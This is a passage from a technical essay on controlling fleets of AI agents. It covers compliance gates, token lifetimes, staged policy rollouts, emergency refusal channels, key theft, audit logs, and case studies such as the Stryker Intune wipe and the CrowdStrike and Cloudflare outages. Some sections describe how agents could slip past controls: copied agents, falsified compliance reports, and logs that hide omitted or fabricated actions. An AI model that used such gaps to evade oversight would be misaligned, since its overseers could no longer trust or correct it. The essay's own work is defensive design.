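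Because events can now end access early, Microsoft lets CAE tokens last much longer. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) puts the limit at 28 hours, compared with 60 to 90 minutes for ordinary tokens, and cautions that longer lifetimes are not necessarily good. Microsoft reasons that a longer token makes applications more stable without weakening security. That holds only if the events arrive, because a service that misses one will keep accepting the token until it expires, which can now take about 20 times as long.

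Applied to one example agent, the documented times give these numbers of calls:

| Limit | Time | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event under CAE | Up to 15 minutes | 450 |
| Ordinary token | 60 to 90 minutes | 1,800 to 2,700 |
| Routine Intune check-in | About 8 hours | 14,400 |
| CAE token, if the service misses the event | Up to 28 hours | 50,400 |
| Compliance period, shortest setting | 1 day | 43,200 |
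| Compliance period, default | 30 days | 1.3 million |

The choice of events matters too. When Microsoft launched CAE, it covered disabled accounts, changed passwords and signs of account takeover, but left changes in a device's state for later. An operator that relies on device compliance should test whether a device that falls out of compliance loses its existing session. Public measurements are limited. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) describes tests by Fabian Bader, who timed 15 scenarios on one Microsoft service but ran the series only once. In some of them, such as a deleted account, even ordinary tokens stopped working before they expired.

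### The attack on Stryker

On 11 March 2026, attackers disrupted the medical technology company Stryker, apparently by using its own device-management console. An anonymous source told Krebs on Security (2026) that the attackers had used Intune to send a remote wipe to every connected device. Security Affairs' *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* relays a report by the security news site BleepingComputer that the attackers took over an administrator's account, created a new account with the highest privileges, and wiped nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00 a.m. UTC.

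The number of devices is uncertain. Handala, the group that claimed responsibility, put it at more than 200,000, and The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran's Ministry of Intelligence* also uses that figure. The lower figure seems more reliable because Handala had a reason to exaggerate. The US Justice Department has linked the group's website to Iran's intelligence ministry.

Official statements support the outline of this account. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) describe an attack on the company's internal Microsoft environment that disrupted orders, manufacturing and shipping. Stryker first said that it had found no malware, then reported on 23 March that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity. The file could not spread, but attackers who controlled Intune would not have needed it to, because Intune already had a connection to every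 device. A week after the attack, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) warned organisations about attackers who misuse "legitimate endpoint management software" and advised them, among other measures, to require a second administrator's approval for wipes.

Stryker said shipping delays after the attack had led hospitals to reschedule some operations that needed custom-made implants. Prosecutors said the attack had interfered with emergency care in Maryland, where clinicians had to fall back on radio and verbal descriptions. MassDevice reports that Stryker's factories were fully running again by 9 April, and that the company expected a material effect on its first-quarter results.

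At the reported rate, the attackers wiped about seven devices a second. They could have erased the machines running all 2,000 agents in the example in under five minutes, before most people could notice the problem and find someone with the power to stop it.

Three days after the attack, Microsoft (2026) recommended giving each administrator only the permissions and devices that the job requires, granting high privileges for a limited time, and requiring a sign-in method that resists phishing. The second approval applies to commands sent through Intune's programming interface as well as its console. This matters because Microsoft says the console's bulk actions cover up to 100 devices at a time, so anyone wiping 80,000 would probably write a script.

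Creating an administrator should also require approval, as Microsoft recommends for roles within Intune. Otherwise, an attacker who can create administrators can use one to approve another's commands. WWT's *How the "Stryker" Intune Wipe Incident Highlights a Critical Gap* describes another safeguard, which pauses wipes for human review once their number passes a threshold.

In a fleet of agents, one authorised person should be able to block an agent's access, because blocking is often urgent and can be reversed. Deleting an agent's machine or saved work is rarely urgent and can't be undone, so it should require two people and be subject to an hourly limit. An attacker with one stolen account could still halt the fleet, but the operator could restart it with its data intact.

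### How agents differ from phones

Unlike a phone, an agent is software that anyone with access to its files can copy. If the agent's credential is among those files, the copy can report itself as compliant too. Device management solves this by tying the credential to hardware. A Windows device keeps its Entra identity in a security chip, and resetting the chip forces the device to enrol again. A fleet operator could do the same by enrolling the machine and its enforcer instead of each agent. A copy on the same machine would then go through the same enforcer and use the same budget, while a copy elsewhere would have no valid identity.

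Enrolling machines rather than agents also keeps the list of what to manage short. If each of the 2,000 agents ran for ten minutes before another replaced it, the fleet would go through 288,000 agents a day. Intune removes a device's record 180 days after its certificate expires. If agents were enrolled and their records removed on that schedule, the list would contain more than 50 million agents that no longer exist.

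Agents also start too quickly for Intune's methods. Even if an agent checked in every three minutes, it could make 90 calls before its first check-in. Microsoft warns that a new device may take minutes or hours to appear in a group that Intune fills automatically, and the device doesn't receive the group's policies until then. An agent therefore needs its policy before its first call, and its enforcer should refuse every call until the policy arrives.

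An employee might also run an agent on a machine that nobody enrolled, perhaps with a password copied from a work laptop. No policy reaches that machine, but a compliance gate still works because the database rejects any connection without proof of compliance. The gate protects only the services that require it, so the agent could still send company data to an outside website.

Employers can have only limited control over personal devices. Apple offers a separate form of enrolment for them, which it says protects company information while preserving the owner's privacy. Google does not let employers factory-reset a personally owned Android phone that has a separate work profile. The Stryker attack shows why owners might want such limits, since an employee told the Irish Examiner that people with Outlook on their personal phones had lost everything on those phones.

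For agents on a personal laptop, the employer could ask for reports on the enforcer and its policy version, but not for a list of the owner's files or apps. Any remote deletion should cover only the agent's credentials and work data. Employees who reject even this could use an agent on a company machine.

Compliance reports come from software on a managed device, and someone who controls that software can falsify them. In an agent fleet, the enforcer should therefore sign its reports with a key that the agent cannot use.

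### A compliance gate for the example fleet

The example authority could build its gate on the poll that each decision point already makes once a minute to check for a new policy. Each decision point includes in that poll a signed report with its policy version and confirmation that its enforcer is running. Because the report travels with the existing poll, the load stays at 33 requests a second. If the report is in order, the authority returns one pass that allows writes for two minutes and another that allows reading customer records for 20 minutes. The enforcer attaches the right pass to each call, and the database refuses calls without one.

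The passes work like the leases described earlier, except that the database checks them, because a lease that only the enforcer checks is useless if someone disables the enforcer.

At noon, the authority stops issuing write passes to record-keeping agents. Existing passes expire by 12:02, so each agent can make at most 60 more calls. To revoke the passes sooner, the authority can send the database an event, as Microsoft Entra does under Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE). Only the database has to receive the event, rather than 2,000 decision points. Microsoft makes its passes last longer because events usually arrive, but the authority should keep the two-minute limit because it still applies if an event is lost.

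The gate treats the difficult cases like this:

| Case | What happens to database writes |
|---|---|
| The machine that lost its link at 11:58 | Its last write pass expires by noon |
| A machine whose enforcer has stopped | It sends no valid report, and its pass expires within two minutes |
| A copy of an agent on an unenrolled machine | It never has a pass |
| A job scheduled earlier under another account | The database refuses it only if that account also needs a pass |

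Ordinary rule changes need a grace period. If the authority denied passes to every decision point with an old version, publishing a new version would immediately make the whole fleet noncompliant. Accepting the previous version for ten more minutes avoids this, but lets each agent make up to 300 calls under the old rule. Urgent withdrawals should have no grace period.

The short passes make the fleet depend more on the authority than a company's laptops depend on Intune. A ten-minute outage of the authority would stop database writes in the example fleet for eight or nine minutes, while an Intune outage of the same length would hardly matter because, by default, a laptop can go 30 days without reporting.

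## Changing policy safely and surviving a failed or compromised authority

An authority that can withdraw a permission from 2,000 agents within a minute can send them all a faulty rule just as quickly. Since 2024, three large technology companies have caused outages by sending a faulty update to all their machines at once, and their reports show which precautions were missing.

### Outages caused by a central change

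CrowdStrike's security software runs on customers' computers and receives frequent updates about new attack techniques. *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (CrowdStrike, 2024) explains how one of these updates crashed Windows computers around the world. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (Ventrata, 2025) reproduces Google's report on the failure of the service that checks requests to Google Cloud against policies and quotas. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for many websites, had two outages within three weeks. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes the first, and Cloudflare (2025) describes the second.

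| Outage | Change | Spread | Missing check | Recovery | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024 | New detection rules | Windows computers online during a 78-minute period | The validator expected 21 inputs, but the software supplied 20 | About 99% of installations back online after ten days | Release in stages, with customers choosing when |
| Google Cloud, 12 June 2025 | A quota policy with blank fields | Worldwide in seconds | The software could not handle blank fields | 40 minutes to turn off the faulty check, up to 2 hours 40 minutes in one region | Spread policy data gradually |
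| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | A database change that doubled the size of a file for detecting bots | Whole network, with a new file every five minutes | Nothing rejected an oversized file before use | 3 hours for most traffic, over 5½ for everything | Check internal files as strictly as customers' input |
| Cloudflare, 5 December 2025 | An emergency switch that turned off a test rule | Whole network in about a minute | Nobody had tried the switch on this type of rule | 25 minutes | Release settings gradually, with automatic reversal |

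All three companies already released new software in stages, but sent data and settings to every machine at once. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new software to its own staff first, then to early adopters, and let customers stay one or two versions behind. None of this applied to detection rules, which CrowdStrike classed as configuration data. A policy bundle is also data, so an operator of agents could easily make the same mistake.

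Staged software releases also failed to reveal the faults. Google had installed the new code region by region from 29 May, but the faulty part did not run until a policy that used it arrived two weeks later. CrowdStrike's fault went undetected through a stress test and four successful releases because every earlier rule accepted any value for the 21st input. A rule that uses a field for the first time therefore needs its own test.

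Some faults produce wrong decisions instead of errors. On 18 November, Cloudflare's older software kept running but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also blocked real people. An enforcer with a bad default value could refuse legitimate calls, or allow forbidden ones, without triggering an alarm.

AI services have had the same problem. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change disrupted a safety filter shared by all of Google's Gemini models, and customers received errors for almost two hours until engineers reversed it. Google Cloud (2026) lists mandatory validation checkpoints during releases among the remedies.

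### Releasing a rule in stages

Suppose the example authority wants to lower the limit on database updates from 100 rows to 50. The change is not urgent, so the authority can test it in several steps.

The authority **replays recorded calls** under the old and new policies and compares the decisions. Replaying all 86.4 million calls that the fleet makes in a day would take one process nearly eight days at the rate Fatmi measured, but a sample of a million would take about two hours. Only decisions on updates of 51 to 100 rows should change. The authority should also write test calls for any field that the recorded calls do not use. CrowdStrike now tests every field in its rule types with specific values.

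**An administrator can run a policy without enforcing it.** AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes how to do this on AWS's agent gateway. The policy engine evaluates the trial policy on every live request but only logs the result. A counter shows how many decisions the policy would have changed, and AWS treats a sustained zero as the main sign that enforcing the policy will not block current traffic. A lower row limit should change some decisions, so someone has to check that those changes are intended. New policies take effect immediately by default, so the administrator has to select the logging mode.

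A logged trial leaves two effects untested. AWS compares each trial policy separately with the enforced ones, so the counter does not show what two trial policies would do together. The log also cannot show how agents would react to being refused. An agent refused an update of 80 rows might send two updates of 40, which the new limit would allow.

**Enforce it on a few agents.** If a fault affects a proportion p of the fleet, the probability that a trial on n randomly chosen agents includes none of the affected ones is about

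(1 − p)ⁿ.

| Agents with the fault | Missed by a trial on 20 | Missed by a trial on 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 560 (28%) | 0.001 | Practically never |
| 100 (5%) | 0.36 | 0.00004 |
| 10 (0.5%) | 0.90 | 0.37 |

If a fault affects 5% of the fleet, a trial on 20 agents would miss it more than one time in three, while a trial on 59 would catch it 95% of the time. The sample has to include every type of agent, because a trial on 200 record-keeping agents would never reveal a fault that affects only billing agents.

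The trial also has to last long enough. Twenty agents make 6,000 calls in ten minutes, so a trial of that size would miss a fault that appears once in 10,000 calls 55% of the time. With 200 agents and half an hour, the trial would cover 180,000 calls and almost certainly reveal the fault. Either trial could still miss a fault in a job that runs once a month.

**The authority should release a new policy in stages.** It could start with 20 agents for ten minutes, continue with 200 for half an hour, and then include the rest. It should decide beforehand what will stop the release, such as a crashed enforcer, a missing receipt or more refusals than expected from the logged trial. Cloudflare's repair plan, *Code Orange* (2025), requires each team to define its measures of success, its release steps and its response to failure. If a step fails, software reverses the release without waiting for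 a person.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that this process now covers configuration for the products that handle customer traffic. In one system, updates go to free customers first and reach the most critical services more slowly. The example authority could likewise update the payroll agents last. Repairs need the same caution, since a change from Cloudflare's repair programme broke part of its service on 20 February 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026).

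### Urgent withdrawals and a channel for refusals

The staged schedule is far too slow for the noon withdrawal. Agents still waiting for the new version would make about 2.2 million tool calls over 40 minutes, compared with about 30,000 if every decision point received the new version at its next one-minute poll.

One solution is to add a fast channel that can carry only refusals. Ordinary policies would still go out in stages, while an urgent refusal would go to every enforcer at once. If the current policy allows the set of calls P and the fast channel refuses the set F, agents may make the calls in

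P \ F.

This set can never be larger than P, so the channel cannot give an agent a new permission, even if someone makes a mistake or steals the channel's key. It is therefore reasonable to let one authorised person send an urgent refusal without waiting for others.

Cloudflare's December outage is the best evidence that such a channel can still be dangerous. The emergency switch could only turn rules off. Staff had used it before, and they followed the written procedure, but nobody had used it on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The software skipped the rule correctly, then failed when it tried to read the missing result. The outage affected sites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. Cloudflare was turning off a check rather than adding a refusal, but either action sends a rarely used instruction to every machine at once.

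A refusal can also do harm when the software works correctly. Blocking all database writes could prevent agents from freezing accounts after signs of fraud, or interrupt a transfer after money has left one account but before it reaches the other. An attacker who gained control of the channel could stop the whole fleet, much as attackers disrupted Stryker through its device-management console.

The fast channel is still worth having if the authority limits what the channel can do. Each refusal should have a fixed form that names a tool, a target and a group of agents, so that engineers can test every type in advance. Refusing everything, or blocking a protected action such as an account freeze, should require a second signature. The authority should also rehearse each type of refusal every month by refusing calls to a dummy tool.

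The authority can briefly test even an urgent refusal. If it sends the refusal to 20 agents ten seconds before the rest, the other 1,980 can make at most 9,900 calls in that time. The trial would catch an immediate crash like the one at Cloudflare. When ten seconds is too long, the database's owner can remove the agents' write permission directly.

Lifting a refusal restores a permission, so it should require the same approval as an ordinary policy. A refusal should not expire by itself, because the permission could then return unnoticed. The refusal should stay in force until the enforcer has a full policy version that includes the withdrawal.

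### Returning to earlier rules

Suppose version 42 removes the permission to write to the production database but also contains an error that blocks all reading of customer records. The authority wants the old rules back, but every enforcer that has loaded version 42 now rejects version 41. Turning off that check would let an attacker replay any old policy, so the authority has to reissue the old content under a new number:

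1. It retrieves version 41's rule files from an archive and checks their hashes against the original manifest.
2. It adds the refusal of database writes, which version 41 lacks.
3. It creates a new manifest with the number 43 and the current date.
4. The keyholders sign version 43, and the distributor sends it out.

Without the second step, the repair would restore the permission that the authority withdrew at noon. The fast channel partly protects against this mistake, because its refusals apply whichever bundle is in force. The unchanged files keep the same hashes, so reviewers only need to examine the addition.

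Cloudflare recovered from its November outage in a similar way. Engineers stopped the system producing faulty files, tested an older file and put it into the distribution queue by hand. It reached the whole network about six minutes later. Finding the cause had taken almost three hours, partly because good and bad files alternated at first. Prince writes that staff initially suspected an attack because the network kept recovering and failing again.

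A corrected policy helps only if the enforcer can still load it. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it, but a crashed computer could not simply download the correction. An enforcer should therefore test a new policy in a separate process and keep enforcing the old one until the new one passes. If it fails, the enforcer should report the failure and continue with the old policy, minus anything the fast channel has refused.

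Cloudflare now follows a similar order. Its software first tries the last configuration that worked, and fails open or closed only if that configuration is unavailable. For agents, the old policy should also have a time limit. Otherwise, an attacker who could make version 42 fail on one machine could keep version 41 in force there indefinitely.

### A stolen signing key

Requiring several signatures, as TUF does, protects against the theft of one key but makes it harder to sign anything quickly. Suppose each of five keyholders is unreachable 20% of the time, each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year, and all these events are independent.

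| Signatures required | Chance that thieves get enough keys in a year | Chance that too few keyholders are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 4.9% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.001% | 5.8% |

These figures support requiring one signature for an urgent refusal, two for an ordinary policy and three for replacing keys. The risk of theft is higher than the table suggests, because one phishing campaign or one flaw in a shared type of security device could expose several keys at once. The keyholders should therefore use different types of security device and keep them in different places.

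In Microsoft's proposed design, an operator can respond to the theft of a signing key by adding the key's fingerprint to a blocklist in the trust file. The loader then rejects everything signed with that key, including the authority's genuine policies, so the operator should normally deliver the current policy under a new key before blocking the old one. If the thief has already published a harmful policy, though, the operator should block the stolen key at once and accept that some agents will stop.

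The blocklist has to reach every machine through the organisation's ordinary configuration tools. If the tool contacts each machine every 15 minutes, the thief's key could remain usable for that long. An enforcer that is already running also has to reload its policy before the block takes effect.

Old keys need protection too, because they can remain valid after they are replaced. Microsoft's sample trust file keeps the previous key valid until bundles signed with it are too old to load, which takes a year by default. The authority should keep its recovery key offline and away from the ordinary signing keys, so that it can still revoke bundles signed with a stolen key if it has no other trusted key.

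The transparency log can reveal the theft. A simple program could check each new entry against the list of policies that the keyholders have approved and raise an alarm if the entry is not on the list. Enforcers could also apply new refusals immediately but wait ten minutes before applying any new permission. The delay would give staff time to react to the alarm and would hardly matter for routine changes.

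If an attacker steals three of the five root keys, they can sign a replacement key list that every enforcer will accept. Staff would then have to install new root keys on each machine by a separate route, such as a fresh system image.

### When the authority is unreachable

An outage can lock out the people who need to repair it. Google's status page depended on the infrastructure that had failed, so the company posted nothing there for about an hour. Cloudflare controls access to its internal tools with its own security products, so both of its outages kept staff from using tools they needed. Cloudflare has since built backup access for 18 important services, and more than 200 employees took part in a drill on 7 April 2026.

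The example authority should be able to sign and send version 43 without using any system that version 42 might have blocked. If an agent normally uploads new policies through the gateway, a policy that refuses all tool calls would also block its own replacement. Staff need a manual way to send policies, an archive of earlier policies and a list of enforcers, all outside the fleet's control.

**Local emergency refusal.** An administrator at each site could have a key whose only power is to add refusals on that site's machines. This would work even if the authority were offline for days. Microsoft (2026) describes a blunter tool in its toolkit, a kill switch for terminating agents.

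**Fallback rules.** Agents' permissions shrink during the first 20 minutes of lost contact, and those that remain are too restrictive for some longer outages. The authority could sign a fallback policy in advance and store it on every machine. For example, the policy might let a few payroll agents read employee records for another day but block all payments and database writes.

An old fallback policy could restore a permission that the authority has since withdrawn. To prevent this, the enforcer should allow only the calls in

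(P ∩ B) \ F,

where P is what the last policy it received allows, B is what the fallback allows, and F is what the fast channel or a local administrator has refused. A machine that missed the noon withdrawal still has version 41 as P, so B must exclude database writes.

After their outages, Google and Cloudflare both planned to let more requests through when a check stops working. That makes sense for quotas and bot scores, since skipping them for an hour usually does little harm. It is a poor approach for checks on permission to change customer records or make payments.

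If the authority cannot recover, three of the five root keyholders can transfer its role to a second site by signing a new list of keys. The second site needs a copy of the policy archive and the highest version number already used. Without that number, it might reuse an old one, and every enforcer would reject the policy.

Recovery can cause another outage if all the machines reconnect at once. In some of Google's larger regions, servers overloaded the database they depended on as they restarted, and engineers had to slow the restarts in at least one of those regions. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), a copy of Google's updates, shows that the last product to recover took almost seven and a half hours.

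Google has promised to make its systems wait a random time before each retry, and wait longer after repeated failures. Suppose the example authority can answer 100 requests a second when it comes back. If all 2,000 decision points retry every second, they send 20 times that many. Once their waits average 40 seconds, they send 50 requests a second.

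## Running the system inside an organisation

Separate keys and staged releases protect the fleet only if different people control them. An administrator who can write, approve, sign and audit rules could create a rule allowing payments to a fake supplier, send it to all 2,000 agents and then certify the records as correct. Honest administrators also need someone else to check their rules, because people tend to miss their own errors.

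### Who writes, approves, signs and audits

The example organisation could divide the work like this:

| Task | Who does it | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Write | An engineer on the database team | Cannot approve or sign the rule |
| Approve | The manager responsible for customer records, and a security officer | Cannot change the text |
| Sign | Two of the five keyholders | Sign only a file whose hash matches the approved one |
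| Audit | Internal audit | Can read policies and logs but not change them |

Signing is a separate task because someone could swap the file after approval. If one of the approvers is an auditor, a different auditor should review the policies afterwards. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) recommends that a body outside the technology department, such as internal audit or a board's risk committee, oversee how agents are set up. For teams too small to have such departments, *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) suggests separate keys, read-only observers or an outside audit service.

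Software has to enforce the division. *ContextNest* (2026), a design for controlling the documents that agents rely on, prevents anyone from publishing a version they wrote. The check runs on the server, so a modified app cannot skip it.

Intune's second-approver feature, which CISA recommended after the Stryker attack, is a working example. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* describes the steps. An administrator requests a change and gives a reason, a member of a named group approves it, and the requester then completes it. Even administrators with the highest role cannot approve their own requests. Requests expire after three days without action. Intune does not notify approvers of new requests, so anyone with an urgent request has to contact them directly.

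An organisation can also block the feature's setup by requiring approval for role changes before it has given the approvers the roles they need. Nobody can then assign those roles until someone deletes the requirement. The example authority should rehearse its approval process before relying on it.

Someone also has to be responsible for what each agent does. In a poll by ISACA (2026), a professional body for IT auditors, 20% of respondents did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm. Zorz (2026) interviewed Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio for *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*. Nandakumara would hold the business leader who approved the agent's use responsible for the outcome, and the head of security responsible for the agent's limits and for how quickly someone can stop it.

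### Company-wide minimums and exceptions

Business units often need their own rules. As with bundles from several publishers, a refusal should override any permission. If U is the set of calls that a unit's rules allow and R is the set that company-wide rules refuse, the unit's agents may make the calls in

U \ R.

If the company-wide limit is 100 rows, the finance department can set 20 for its own agents but not 500.

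Racioppi's design, Mandato, applies a similar rule whenever one party passes authority to another. The new permission may not cover more tools or last longer than the original, and it must keep every condition and any requirement for human confirmation. In the product Shaw tested, a role can make the organisation's default for outages stricter but not looser. This restriction gives little protection because the product's default is already loose.

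Checking each unit separately is also not enough to enforce a limit on their combined total. Five departments could each set a daily spending limit of $10,000, within the company's limit, and together spend $50,000 a day. Racioppi lists the interaction between quotas and delegation as an unsolved design question.

An exception loosens a company-wide rule, so a unit cannot grant one to itself. Suppose the payroll department needs 40 agents to keep writing to the production database after the noon withdrawal. The security team would have to remove those agents' payroll writes, X, from its refusal, R. If the exception expired at 5:00 p.m., the agents could make the calls in U \ (R \ X) until then, and only those in U \ R afterwards. The exception needs the same approvals as any other new permission.

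The end time should be part of the signed rule, so that each enforcer can end the exception by its own clock even if it has lost contact with the authority. The exception should also limit the number of operations, because the 40 agents can still make 360,000 calls in five hours. A limit of 200 writes per agent would cap the total at 8,000 writes.

The authority should record who asked for each exception, who approved it and why, and should require a new approval to extend it. Nandakumara observes that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". An expiry date on each exception makes sure that the restriction takes effect. If payroll asks for the same exception every month, the authority should write a permanent, narrow rule for payroll.

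Mandato also lets the responsible person approve a refused or escalated action afterwards. This adds a signed record and leaves the original refusal in the log. It is useful for documenting emergency work, but it cannot recover a payment.

### When the agent's supplier delivers the rules

An organisation may use a supplier's distributor instead of running its own. For example, Anthropic's servers deliver Claude Code's server settings, and OpenAI's servers deliver Codex's cloud requirements. The customer depends on the supplier to keep the service running, keep intruders out, deliver the rules unchanged and report accurately which machines have them. The supplier also decides what its software does when delivery fails.

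| | Supplier signs and delivers | Customer signs, supplier delivers | Customer signs and delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could forge a rule | An intruder at the supplier or in the customer's administrator account | Someone with enough of the customer's keys | Someone with enough of the customer's keys |
| Who could withhold a rule | The supplier, or an intruder there | The supplier, or an intruder there | An intruder in the customer's distributor |
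| Who repairs an outage | Supplier | Supplier | Customer |

The middle arrangement is a good compromise if the enforcer can check the customer's own key and send its receipts directly to the customer.

A self-hosted distributor lets the customer control when policies are delivered and keep its own record of deliveries. If the supplier also hosts the model, however, the agents may still stop when the supplier's systems fail. The customer also relies on the supplier's enforcer, which an update could change. The customer should therefore test each new version with a harmless call that the policy forbids, and keep some controls of its own, such as the permissions on its database.

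Customers may learn of a breach at a supplier long after it happens. Kiteworks' *AI Governance Gap Continues Growing* (2026) cites a study of 136 breaches at suppliers in which the median time from break-in to disclosure was 73 days. One example agent could make about 3.2 million calls in that time. In Kiteworks' own survey, 19% of organisations had never tested whether they could cut off a supplier's access.

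Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, advises buyers to ask suppliers who writes each record of an agent's actions, and whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain it. A buyer that can see only the supplier's summary page cannot independently check a delivery.

### Measuring whether the fleet is under control

The example authority could track these measures:

| Measure | Definition |
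|---|---|
| Coverage | Agents whose enforcer has confirmed the current policy, divided by all agents on an independent list |
| Share on the current version | Enforcers reporting the current version, divided by all enforcers that report |
| Propagation time | Time from publication to an enforcer's receipt, given as the median and the 99th percentile |
| Revocation latency | Time from the decision to revoke until the last enforcer refuses the action |
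| Unexplained silence | Number of listed enforcers that have stopped reporting without a recorded reason, and the longest such silence |

Even when nearly all enforcers have the current policy, the few that don't may handle many of the fleet's calls or its dangerous actions. Suppose the fleet used 50 shared gateways and 49 of them, or 98%, had the current policy. If the remaining gateway served the 400 agents that make payments, it would handle 12,000 calls a minute, a fifth of the fleet's total, under the old rules. The authority should therefore also calculate the share of calls handled under the current policy, both overall and for dangerous actions.

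The list of agents must come from a source other than the enforcers. A list built from enforcers' reports would omit any agent without an enforcer, so coverage could appear to be 100% when it isn't. Better sources are the system that starts agents, the service that issues their credentials, and the login records of the databases they use.

Kaptein and colleagues propose keeping a list of agents that records each one's purpose, risk class, owner and tools, along with a hash of its definition at registration. The hash shows whether someone has changed the agent since then. The authority should check that every listed agent has an enforcer reporting for it, and that no enforcer is reporting for an unlisted agent.

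### How many organisations can list or stop their agents

Surveys from 2026 suggest that many organisations could not calculate these measures. Most of the sponsors sell related products or services. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey and helped write its questions. Okta, which sells identity software, published *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026). ISACA, which sells AI training, published more results from its poll in *The AI Security Gap* (2026). EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) covers a survey by the consulting firm EY and Oxford Economics.

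| Survey | Sample | Sponsor | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | 418 IT and security professionals | Token Security | 82% had found unknown agents in the past year, and 21% had a formal process for retiring agents |
| Okta | 306 security executives | Okta | 47% were confident they could identify all their agents, and 26% could revoke an agent's access within minutes |
| ISACA | Over 3,400 professionals in IT audit, security and related fields | ISACA | 56% did not know how long halting an AI system would take, and 12% had a documented, regularly tested way to do it |
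| Kiteworks | 459 security, compliance and technology professionals | Kiteworks | 21% had deployed a "kill switch" for AI, and half could not produce a full record of AI access within one business day |
| EconoTimes | 1,754 business and government leaders | EY and Oxford Economics | 6% had monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents |

These are people's own estimates, and the ISACA and Kiteworks questions cover AI systems generally. Comparing answers within one survey is more informative. In the Cloud Security Alliance's sample, 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents, yet 82% had recently found unknown ones, so at least half were in both groups. Some of them may have become confident because they had searched for unknown agents.

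Zorz reports a similar gap among 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. 84% said they could see how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

### An acceptance test for the fleet

Suppose the authority publishes version 42 at noon, and its independent list has 2,000 agents. The enforcers for 1,960 of them confirm within a minute, the enforcers for another 30 confirm within an hour, and the enforcers for the remaining 10 never confirm.

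| Time after publication | Confirmed | Coverage | Unconfirmed | Most calls a minute under the old policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1,960 | 98% | 40 | 1,200 |
| 1 hour | 1,990 | 99.5% | 10 | 300 |
| 1 day | 1,990 | 99.5% | 10 | 300 |

Only the coverage and the count of silent enforcers reveal the ten that have not confirmed. Several other measures look excellent. The median propagation time is under a minute, and every enforcer that reports has the current version. If the fast group takes 30 seconds on average and the slow group 30 minutes, the mean for all enforcers that confirm is 57 seconds. The 99th percentile is the time of the 1,980th enforcer, which could be up to an hour, but it would be the same if the last 20 never confirmed.

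The software-architecture project arc42 gives sample criteria for this kind of test. All enforcement points should receive a new policy within 15 minutes, and at least 99.5% of requests should be decided under the active policy. The example fleet fails the first criterion because ten enforcers never confirm. After an hour, it only just meets the second if all its agents are equally busy.

The noon withdrawal should count as a fail. The ten agents could make 18,000 calls in an hour and 432,000 in a day, and any of those calls could be a forbidden write. If their permissions lapse after two minutes without renewal, they can make at most 600 calls in total. That makes the failure much less dangerous, but the authority still has to check the database's log.

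A better criterion for an urgent withdrawal is that, within two minutes, every listed enforcer either confirms the new policy or loses access to the database. The operator could meet this criterion by automatically blocking any enforcer that has not confirmed.

The operator then has to find out why the ten were silent. If six had been retired but never removed from the list, coverage would rise to 1,990 of 1,994, or 99.8%. The test would still fail, because the other four could make 120 calls a minute. The operator should repair those four agents and run the test again.

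### What an auditor can check from signed records

An auditor may need to establish which rules an agent was following months earlier. Mandato, which Racioppi published in August 2026, records the time of every decision, the call, the versions of the permissions applied, the result of each test in the rule, and the outcome. It can replace sensitive details with hashes, so the organisation can later prove what a value was without storing it in the log. The records form a hash chain, and an outside service regularly timestamps a summary of the newest ones.

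With these records, an auditor can check that the right person signed each permission and that nobody widened it when passing it on. The auditor can also repeat a decision, given the original facts, because no language model takes part in it. Comparing each record's policy version and time with the authority's publication dates reveals stale decisions, such as any made under version 41 after noon. *CATP* (2026), a design for signed receipts, supports this by copying the policy's hash from the record made at the time of the decision, so later changes to the policy file do not affect the evidence.

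Racioppi acknowledges that an operator could still suppress entries in the records before the next outside timestamp. With hourly timestamps, up to 3.6 million of the example fleet's decisions would be vulnerable at any one time.

A logged decision also does not prove that the action happened. In Shaw's tests, 4,548 decisions, or 3.6% of the total, reached the client after it had stopped waiting. If the client fails closed, the log can contain an "allow" for a call that never ran. Racioppi writes that the constraints limit "*authority*, not *judgment*", so a permitted call can still be a bad idea.

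The largest gap is actions that never reached the log. Racioppi argues that Mandato's log is complete because tool servers accept connections only from its gateway. The log is complete only if every server has this restriction, which cannot be confirmed from the log.

Zhao shows why a signature does not help, using the same kind of proof that Liu, Yu and Zhang used for revocations. An agent's log is the same whether or not the agent made a forbidden call without recording it, so the log alone can never show that the agent obeyed the rule. In an experiment Zhao cites, a hash-chained log kept by an agent's own software revealed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software revealed all of them.

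Zhao therefore recommends defining a claim before checking it, including the policy version and period it covers, the records needed to check it and who writes those records. The example authority might claim that no record-keeping agent wrote to the production database between 12:02 and midnight. One such write in the database's log would contradict the claim. To support the claim, the authority would need a complete log from the database, with every write traced to its source.

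A third verdict is "undecidable". In Zhao's invented example, an agent's signed log lists three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The auditor cannot tell who sent the fourth, because a person may also have used the account. The example operator can avoid this problem by giving each agent its own database account.

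## Using the design for regulatory control

A government may want to use the same machinery that an operator uses to control its own agents, for example to stop agents from placing trades during a market crash. It could do so in three ways:

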